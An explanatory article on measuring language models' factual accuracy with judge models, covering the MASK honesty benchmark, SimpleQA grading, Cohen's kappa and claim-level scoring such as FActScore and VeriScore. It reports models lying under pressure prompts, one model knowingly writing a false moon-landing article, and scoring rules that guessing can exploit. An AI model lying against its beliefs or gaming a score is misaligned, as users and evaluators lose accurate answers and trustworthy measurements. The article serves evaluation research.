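# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models with a separate judge, and calibrating the judge

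## What does it mean to measure accuracy independently?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write answers to users' questions. Their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones, so developers and users need to measure factual accuracy, which is how often a model's statements are true. People can do this by marking each answer right or wrong, and these verdicts are called human labels. Labelling is slow and costs money, and a developer comparing several versions of a model may have many thousands of answers to grade. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers.

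*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of reporting the share of answers that the judge marks correct. This raw score depends on the judge as well as the model, because a judge that marks wrong answers correct will raise a model's score even if the model has not improved. Whether a raw score is an independent measurement of accuracy depends on what "accuracy", "independent" and "calibrated" mean, and researchers use each of these words in more than one way.

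### Accuracy, faithfulness, truthfulness and honesty

Several properties that evaluators test are easy to confuse with factual accuracy. An answer is faithful if a given source supports it, even if the source is wrong. A model is truthful if it avoids false statements, so it can remain truthful by replying "I don't know". A model is honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true.

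Suppose a leaflet gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The correct year is 1889. A user pastes the leaflet into a conversation and asks when the tower opened. In the table below, the model's "belief" is the answer it gives to the same question without the leaflet.

| Model's belief | Model's answer | Accurate? | Faithful to the leaflet? | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
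| 1889 | "1889" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1889 | "1899" | no | yes | no | no |
| 1899 | "1899" | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1899 | "1889" | yes | no | yes | no |
| none | "I don't know" | no | makes no claim to check | yes | yes |

Two of the rows contain the same answer, "1899". In one the model contradicts its belief, and in the other it repeats an honest mistake. A judge that sees only the answer and the correct year cannot tell them apart, and it does not need to in order to score factual accuracy. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher's blog post, points out that a model can also assert something true that it does not believe, as in the row where the model gives the right year against its own belief.

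Accuracy and truthfulness differ only when a model declines to answer, which happens often enough to change how models compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that the model must answer from memory, without a web search. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the net score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones. A model with 70 correct and 20 incorrect answers out of 100 therefore ties with one that has 60 correct and 10 incorrect, even though the first is more accurate and the second more truthful. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only correct answers would show an improvement, but its net score of 0.57 was slightly below the older model's, within the margin of error.

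The same card has a separate measure for what Anthropic calls input hallucination, in which a model misrepresents the contents of a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. This is a failure of faithfulness, and it can occur whether or not the input is correct.

The field uses the terms "accuracy", "truthfulness" and "honesty" loosely. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, treats "truthfulness" as another word for accuracy. Developers have also presented accuracy tests as tests of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *The MASK Benchmark*. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information". A model can score higher on such a test just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues make the same criticism of TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions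 designed to draw out common misconceptions. Scores on it first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, and then rose with still larger models.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure the two properties separately. It has 1,500 examples, of which they published 1,000 and held back 500 to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a known truth value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure runs as follows:

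1. The evaluators send the model a pressure prompt. People wrote these prompts to describe situations in which a false statement would serve some other aim, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The model's reply supplies its statement, S.
2. Separately, the evaluators ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they supply the model's belief, B. If not, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
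3. A judge reads the replies and extracts the position that each one takes on the proposition. The rules are strict: a phrase like "some people say" commits the model to nothing.
4. A program compares the positions. If S differs from B, the model has lied. If B differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate.

MASK thus measures the accuracy of the beliefs a model expresses under neutral questioning, which is narrower than the accuracy of everything it writes when people use it. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies.

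The judge in this procedure does not decide what is true or whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues considered asking a judge directly whether the model's statement matched its belief, but found that approach unreliable and hard to interpret. To check the version they adopted, they labelled 150 examples by hand at every step that used the judge. Their final verdicts on lying agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it replied to the pressure prompts, whether it had just lied, using wording meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the automated verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

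Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They tabulate lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the leading models they charted was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples. Responses that were neither honest nor lies were evasions or cases where the model had no belief. The more capable models held correct beliefs on over 70% of the propositions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. If anything, they also lied more, with a correlation of −0.60 between training computation and honesty.

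Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. An example on which a model has no stable belief cannot count as a lie, so it raises the honesty score, as Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page acknowledges. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses there. Larger models also give consistent answers about their beliefs more often, so fewer of their examples are exempt. For example, two models might each lie in half of the cases where they have a stable belief. If the first has such a belief on 60 of 100 examples and the second on 90, the first scores 70% for honesty and the second 55%, even though their tendency to lie is the same. The benchmark's developers have said that the results are similar when they drop the examples without a belief, so this effect probably does not explain the whole correlation.

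The distinction between honesty and accuracy does not depend on that correlation. One reason to accept the distinction is that a model's honesty can change while its knowledge stays the same. When Ren and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking the model to be honest and truthful, Llama-2-7B's honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points, though the line contained no facts. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, which uses the 500 held-back examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% normally and 82% when it reasons at length before answering. Longer reasoning does not always raise the score, since o3-mini scores 50% at its low reasoning setting and 47% at its high one.

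Later reruns show a wide spread between models. The Scale Labs scores range from about 96% down to about 42%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the coding model of that name scores around 45% and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b about 88%. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a simulated social game, reruns the public examples on 12 newer models, with scores including about 48 for Gemini-3-flash and 58 for Kimi-K2.5. An experiment summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that models of similar size and accuracy differed in honesty. The blog replication added seven newer models and found that accuracy still rises with computation. Most of the seven also stayed on or below the original downward trend in honesty, but two were far more honest than the trend predicts and ranked at or near the top for accuracy. A model can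 evidently score high on both measures, but neither score can be used in place of the other.

Mythos 5.1 is a recent example of accuracy and honesty diverging. Its net score on factual questions was close to the best of any Claude model, but its honesty rate on the public MASK examples was lower than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic traced the lower rate to system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) that asked for things like an article claiming the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model labelled the claim false and the request "low-harm", then complied.

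It is debatable whether that is lying. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is intended to make a receiver accept it as true, but they rely on the design of the scenarios to establish intent and do not check it in each reply. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* modifies the grading so that obvious role-play does not count as a lie, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These rates are not comparable with the 63.0% for Grok 2, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from better models rather than the more lenient rule.

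### Two senses of "independent"

In the weaker sense, a judge is independent if it is a different system from the model it grades, which anyone can check by comparing their names. MASK does not always meet this condition. It uses GPT-4o to judge yes-or-no propositions and o3-mini to judge numerical ones, and it also tests both models. This probably does little harm, because the judge only has to identify what a reply asserts and doesn't need to know about the subject, such as poverty rates.

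In the stronger sense, a judge is independent if its errors are unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a judge from another company, trained on much the same text, makes the same error and accepts the answer. The two systems are separate, but their errors are related. This second kind of independence is the one that matters for measuring accuracy, and knowing the names of the systems isn't enough to establish it.

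Anthropic faced this problem when it tested how well an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, followed the company's written principles for its models. The grader was a version of Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Anthropic warned that a model may get favourable scores for reasons unrelated to what is being tested if it reasons about situations the way its grader does. It did not think this had much effect on the results.

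### A judge in numbers

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them correctly. People label every answer, and a judge grades every answer without seeing the labels.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 450 out of 500, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 350 out of 500, or 0.7. The judge accepts 600 of the 1,000 answers in total, so the raw score is 60%, while the true accuracy is 50%. Lee and colleagues use a judge with this sensitivity and specificity as their main example.

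The gap follows from the two rates. On average,

raw score = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

which here gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge made 200 mistakes, and they pull in opposite directions: 150 wrong answers that it accepted push the score up and 50 right answers that it rejected pull it down, for a net error of 100 answers or ten percentage points. A raw score can therefore be correct by luck. A judge that accepted 150 of the wrong answers and also rejected 150 of the right ones would produce a raw score of exactly 50%, with 300 mistakes behind it. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards to correct the score.

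To measure the judge's error rates, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which consists of answers that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge. A judge is sometimes called calibrated once its error rates have been measured this way, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. Confidence calibration is a different sense of the word and applies to judges that state how sure they are. Such a judge's confidence is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

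A judge can have either kind of calibration without the other. The judge in the table was right about 450 of the 600 answers it accepted (75%) and 350 of the 400 it rejected (87.5%). If it reported 75% confidence with every acceptance and 87.5% with every rejection, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its raw score would still be ten points too high. If it reported 99% confidence every time, its confidence would be poorly calibrated, but an evaluator could still calculate its error rates from the table.

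### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often summarise a judge's performance with a single number, the share of answers on which it agrees with the human labels. In the table, the judge and the labels agree on 450 right answers and 350 wrong ones, or 80% of the 1,000 answers.

That sounds better than it is, because a judge that accepted answers at random would also agree with the human labels fairly often. If it accepted 60% of answers, it would accept about 300 of the 500 right ones and reject about 200 of the 500 wrong ones, and so agree with the human labels on about 500 of the 1,000 answers. The judge in the table also accepts 60% of answers, so we would expect 50% agreement from chance alone. In general, chance agreement is the product of the judge's and the human labelers' acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

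Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement a judge covers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the table has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is negative if the judge agrees less than chance would produce.

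Ren and colleagues report 86.4% agreement for MASK, without correcting for chance. If each verdict is either "lie" or "not a lie", and both the people and the automated pipeline found lies in about 40% of the examples, chance agreement would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 and kappa would be roughly 0.7, which is still respectable. With only 150 labelled examples, the agreement figure has a sampling uncertainty of five or six percentage points either way.

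The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the answers are right, as they may well be for a strong model on familiar questions. If the same judge grades 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones at its usual rates, it accepts 810 of the right answers and rejects 70 of the wrong ones, so its agreement with the human labels rises to 88%. A useless judge that accepts everything would agree with 90% of the labels. But its kappa would be 0, because 90% is exactly the agreement expected by chance for that judge, while the real judge's kappa would be about 0.47.

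But kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test set. In the same figures, the judge's kappa fell from 0.6 to 0.47 when that mix changed, although its sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.9 and 0.7. Kappa figures from test sets with different mixes are therefore a poor basis for comparing judges. Neither kappa nor agreement is enough to work out how far a raw score is from the truth, which requires knowing sensitivity and specificity separately.

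## How does a judge grade a short answer against a known one?

The simplest accuracy tests use short questions whose answers people have already settled. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions from OpenAI, includes one about football: which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup? The reference answer, which the people who built the set accepted as correct beforehand, is Wout Weghorst. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the questions and their grading in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each answer goes through the same steps:

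1. The evaluator sends the model the question, without the reference answer.
2. The model replies, perhaps with "Weghorst scored twice in that game".
3. A program copies the question, the reference answer and the reply into a grading prompt, a fixed text that gives the judge its rules and some examples of graded answers.
4. The judge returns a single letter that stands for its verdict.
5. The program counts the verdicts over all the questions.

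The judge only has to decide whether the reply gives the same answer as the reference, which is easier than checking a reply without a reference. Like the judge in MASK, it doesn't need subject knowledge.

### Why comparing text is not enough

A program can also compare two texts without a language model. The strictest rule, exact match, accepts a reply only if it has the same wording as a reference answer, so it would reject "Weghorst scored twice in that game". In the pilot study for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people judged 115 short answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any reply that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. It would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst",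 although van Dijk did not score from open play.

Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a judge for *TruthfulQA* (2021), their set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They further trained a mid-sized version of GPT-3 on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. About 6,900 of these were reference answers, and the rest were model replies that people had labelled. The resulting model, GPT-judge, learned from the reference answers in training but reads only the question and the reply when grading. They intended it only for those 817 questions.

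Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-judge could grade an unfamiliar kind of model by training versions of it without one family of models, then testing them on that family. They reported 90% to 96% agreement with human labels, though agreement fell to about 80% for one model prompted to give long answers. On replies from the largest GPT-3 model, GPT-judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time, against 89.0% for a measure based on shared words. The model was wrong so often that a judge calling every reply false would have reached 79.6%, but GPT-judge's kappa still comes to about 0.88. GPT-judge was less reliable on long or qualified answers. For instance, it marked as false a person's correct explanation that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station.

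SimpleQA's judge is a general-purpose ChatGPT model given written instructions but no special training, so evaluators can use the same method for any set of questions with reference answers.

### Three grades

Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as a true answer. A model could therefore have earned a perfect truthfulness score by giving that answer to every question, so they also reported how many answers were informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

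SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer at any point, even tentatively. For example, if the reference answer is Weghorst, a reply that names him but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is incorrect. A reply that neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

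Small differences in wording can change the grade. If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and replies "Malia", the judge grades the answer as incorrect, but if the model names Malia and says it is unsure about the other daughter, the judge grades the answer as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy only informally, by reading 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade. They disagreed with two of the grades, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.4%. A second check also suggested a low error rate. They had a person answer 1,000 of the questions and gave those answers to the judge, which rejected 56. Of those, 15 turned out to be right. If the 944 answers the judge accepted were all right, it rejected about 1.6% of the right answers. These answers were short, however, and models often write longer ones.

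### Scoring a model that declines to answer

With c correct replies, i incorrect replies and n questions not attempted, Wei and colleagues calculate two figures and combine them in their harmonic mean, called the F-score:

accuracy = c / (c + i + n)

accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + i)

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical models, each asked 1,000 questions. The last two columns show the average score per question if a correct reply scores one point, a question not attempted scores zero, and a wrong reply loses either one point or nine.

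| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | −4.0 |
| Model B | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Model C | 400 | 100 | 500 | 40% | 80% | 53.3% | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Model B gets as many questions right as model A, but declines 200 that A gets wrong. Its accuracy is still 50%, but its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 62.5%. Model C declines half the questions, including some that A gets right, so its accuracy falls to 40% while its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 80%.

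Real models differ in the same way. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted (44.5%, compared with less than 39% for GPT-4o) because it declined 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%.

The F-score is meant as a compromise between the two figures, but it rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to the researcher Adam Kalai, show that a model raises its expected F-score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold is in fact lower. If a model attempts a question it would otherwise have declined, the denominator grows by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong. The numerator grows by 2 if the guess is right, or by 2q on average, where q is the chance of being right. The score therefore rises on average whenever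 q is more than half the current F-score. Model B would gain from any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers closes this loophole. If a wrong answer loses p points, guessing raises the expected score only when q is greater than p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. With the larger penalty, all three models in the table score below zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. Evaluators have to choose p by deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and that depends on what people will use the model for.

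### Repairing the questions and the grading prompt

SimpleQA soon became a standard test, and its flaws began to matter. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), at Google, cut it down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Many of the original questions were near copies of one another, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third asked for dates. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions had sources that disagreed. They also dropped hundreds of questions because the publishers of the source websites restrict how AI companies use them.

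Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions were faulty. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues discarded 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That 12% may overstate the share of faulty questions in the original set, because their earlier steps favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a faulty reference answer is likely to be among those.

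They then looked for replies that confused the judge. They collected replies from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times with the original prompt, at a setting that makes its output more random than usual. Where the ten verdicts disagreed most, they read the replies themselves and found four recurring patterns:

- The reply was correct but added further information or corrected an assumption in the question.
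- The reply gave a number close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour where the reference was 200.
- The reply stated that the information did not exist or was hard to find.
- The reply hedged, or disputed the question without quite refusing to answer.

In the first two patterns, the judge had trouble deciding whether a reply was correct, and in the other two, whether it counted as an attempt to answer.

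Under the revised prompt, the judge should grade only the part of a reply that directly answers the question. The prompt also includes more examples of ways to decline. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. This rule changed the grade from incorrect to not attempted for one of the prompt's own examples, a reply that offers three different pairs of names for Obama's daughters.

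Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, which is 8,282, now allows anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so the judge accepts 8,333, which it used to reject. The new rule is sometimes stricter. For a reference of 120,000, the judge accepted 115,000 under the old prompt but rejects it under the new one. On the same 1,073 questions, the change to ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, although the model had not changed.

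Grading the same reply repeatedly can only reveal verdicts that vary. If a judge makes the same mistake all ten times, its verdicts agree and nobody reads the reply, so finding the mistake requires human labels.

### When the reference answer is incomplete or out of date

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders. Three people graded each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving half marks for partly correct ones. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and GPT-4.1's average kappa with the people was 0.792. Half of the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another, or slightly better. A good judge can evidently apply a reference answer about as consistently as a person can. But because the people and the judges used the same references, a wrong reference could mislead both, and their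 agreement would not reveal the error.

Feng and colleagues designed their main test to catch such errors. They drew 998 answers to trivia and search questions from an existing dataset and had two people label 400 of them. The labellers saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. After a third person settled disagreements, 272 answers counted as correct and 112 as incorrect. The other 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

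The study compared eight existing graders with a new method called FactForm. In FactForm, a language model first searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short note of the relevant facts. The judge then fills in a form about the answer, and a program turns the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets full marks unless it also contains an error about the thing asked. An answer that matches no reference is scored against the note. If the note is inconclusive, the program gives partial credit or relies on the judge's own knowledge. The judge's overall impression makes up a tenth of the final score.

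| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Reply contains a reference answer | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| Judge with a five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Judge with a score from 0 to 1 | 16.9% | 6.2% |
| Judge with a yes-or-no verdict | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Some of these graders give partial credit, so a correct answer that scores 0.75 counts as a quarter of a rejection. The three judges in the table, which were given only the references, rejected 16% to 20% of correct answers. FactForm rejected 8%, but it accepted wrong answers nearly three times as often as the yes-or-no judge.

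Most of FactForm's advantage came from correct answers that were missing from the references. When asked for the largest city in Ohio, one system correctly replied Columbus, but the reference list still gave Cleveland. The yes-or-no judge rejected the answer and FactForm accepted it. The note can also mislead FactForm. A loosely worded note on the Beaufort wind scale led it to accept force 9 as the definition of a gale, when the answer is force 8.

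These error rates directly affect scores. For a model that is right half the time, the raw-score formula gives about 41% with the yes-or-no judge and about 50% with FactForm, whose two kinds of error nearly cancel out here. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives about 72% and 83%, so even FactForm would understate the model's accuracy by about seven points.

The rejection rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because Feng and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers that the dataset's labels marked right and wrong, and about 30% of those marked wrong were in fact correct. The yes-or-no judge made fewer errors than FactForm on answers the dataset had marked right. The table's results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead, FactForm's average error rate was no lower than that of the plain judges on answers that all of them graded.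 FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer. It is most useful when a reference list is old or incomplete, and helps little when the list is good.

### Current scores and the judges behind them

Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 2025 with an F-score of 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5's 52.3%. Claude Opus 4 got 54.1% of its attempted questions right, slightly more than GPT-5's 53.8%, but it declined to answer almost two-thirds of all the questions and finished seventh.

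The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions with Google's grading prompt but reports plain accuracy. Since August 2026 it has also told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had previously declined 82% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the new instruction cut the average share of questions declined from 15% to under 1%. The scores now compare what models know without showing whether a model can tell when it doesn't know an answer.

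AA-Omniscience, by contrast, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, the best model scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

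Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis puts the same rate at 4% for one version of Gemini 4, which nearly always declined or gave a partial answer when it did not give the right one. The leaderboard does not name the judge that graded these replies or give its error rates, so readers cannot correct the scores for the judge's mistakes.

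## How does a judge check a long answer that has no answer key?

Many requests have no single correct answer. If a user types "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England", one good reply might contain thirty facts and another thirty different ones. A typical reply also gets some facts right and others wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A single verdict on the whole reply would hide this mix, so evaluators have a judge break the reply into claims and check each one against evidence.

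### From a reply to a list of verdicts

Most methods follow roughly the same steps, though some merge or skip one:

1. The judge splits the reply into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "His notable film credits include The Game" has to name the actor, Lanny Flaherty.
3. It discards whatever nobody could check, such as advice, opinions, or the remark that a plant pigment "is like a superhero cape".
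4. A program looks up each remaining claim with a search engine, or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and gathers the passages it finds.
5. The judge reads the claim beside the passages and decides whether they support it.
6. A program counts the supported claims and turns the counts into a score.

This procedure tests faithfulness to the passages. It measures factual accuracy only if the passages are correct and would mention the claim if it were true. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and defined their score relative to a knowledge source that users consider reliable.

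Splitting an answer into claims is difficult to do well. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists what a good set of claims needs. Each claim should follow from the original sentence, be checkable and make sense alone. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence and be as fine-grained as the judge can handle. Existing methods differ widely in how finely they split text. Across six test settings, the splitting instructions from FActScore produced an average of 23 claims per text, those from VeriScore, a later method, produced about 8, and a trained splitter called DyDecomp produced fewer than 2.

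Claims that are too fine overlap. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example in which one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, became four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". A model then earns credit four times for much the same fact. Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose its point. If a reply states that a karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist, a judge can confirm that he won and that he has the reputation without checking whether one led to the other.

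*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a sentence only when necessary. It maps which people, places and things the sentence links together. If the links form one compact group, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks the links separately and turns only the unsettled parts into new claims for a second search. Wang and colleagues report better average results than earlier pipelines across five judge models.

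### Turning the verdicts into a score

If a reply contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S / T. Precision alone rewards caution, since a reply with one safe claim scores 100%. Later methods therefore add a measure of recall, which depends on a target number of supported claims, K:

precision P = S / T

recall R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is zero if the evidence supports no claims. For example, if the evidence supports 9 of a reply's 10 claims and K is 20, the reply's precision is 0.9 and its recall is 9 / 20 = 0.45. Its F1@20 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 / 1.35 = 0.6. The table compares this reply with two longer ones at three values of K.

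| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Reply B | 20 | 16 | 80% | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| Reply C | 40 | 24 | 60% | 75% | 75% | 69% |

Each reply ranks first at one of the three values of K, so whoever chooses K can decide the winner. The choice of K also greatly affects real models' scores. *HalluLens* (2025) cites F1 scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but its F1 score at K = 64 was only 73.5.

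Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the replies of all the models they tested, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is normally lower. VeriScore results from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same questions.

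When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). It has the same weakness as SimpleQA's F-score, because an extra claim raises the score on average whenever its chance of passing is more than half the current score. With K at 20, adding any claim with more than a 30% chance of passing would raise reply A's score on average. Once a reply has K supported claims, an extra claim raises the score on average only if it is more likely to pass than the existing ones.

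Recall in this sense counts supported claims regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Such a reply could still have perfect recall if it included enough other facts.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues developed FActScore on biographies, which consist mostly of specific, checkable facts. They asked three systems about 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Paid workers divided the replies into claims, and others checked each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

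Precision was lower for obscure people and for claims near the end of a reply. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested three explanations for the drop in longer replies. The paper attributes the drop mainly to models running out of facts they know well, rather than to early mistakes causing later ones or to the length of the text itself.

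For each of the three systems, at least one automatic variant of FActScore came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three. One variant was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues also found that the most accurate judge of single claims did not always give the most accurate total score. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a smaller model, but most of its mistakes were in accepting unsupported claims, which pushed the total score up. When Min and colleagues combined the smaller model with a second check, its mistakes largely cancelled out.

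The next method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), replaced Wikipedia with Google and allowed several searches per claim. It also added separate steps for rewriting claims and removing irrelevant ones. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced both SAFE and F1@K. SAFE agreed with crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers sided with SAFE in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If SAFE and the workers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims. That figure is probably too high, since both can make the same mistake. The workers had used only Wikipedia to label claims from the FActScore biographies, so some of the disagreement may come from the different sources.

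Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to work on more than biographies. It extracts only claims that describe a single checkable event or state. The judge is given up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. When three people compared its claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money.

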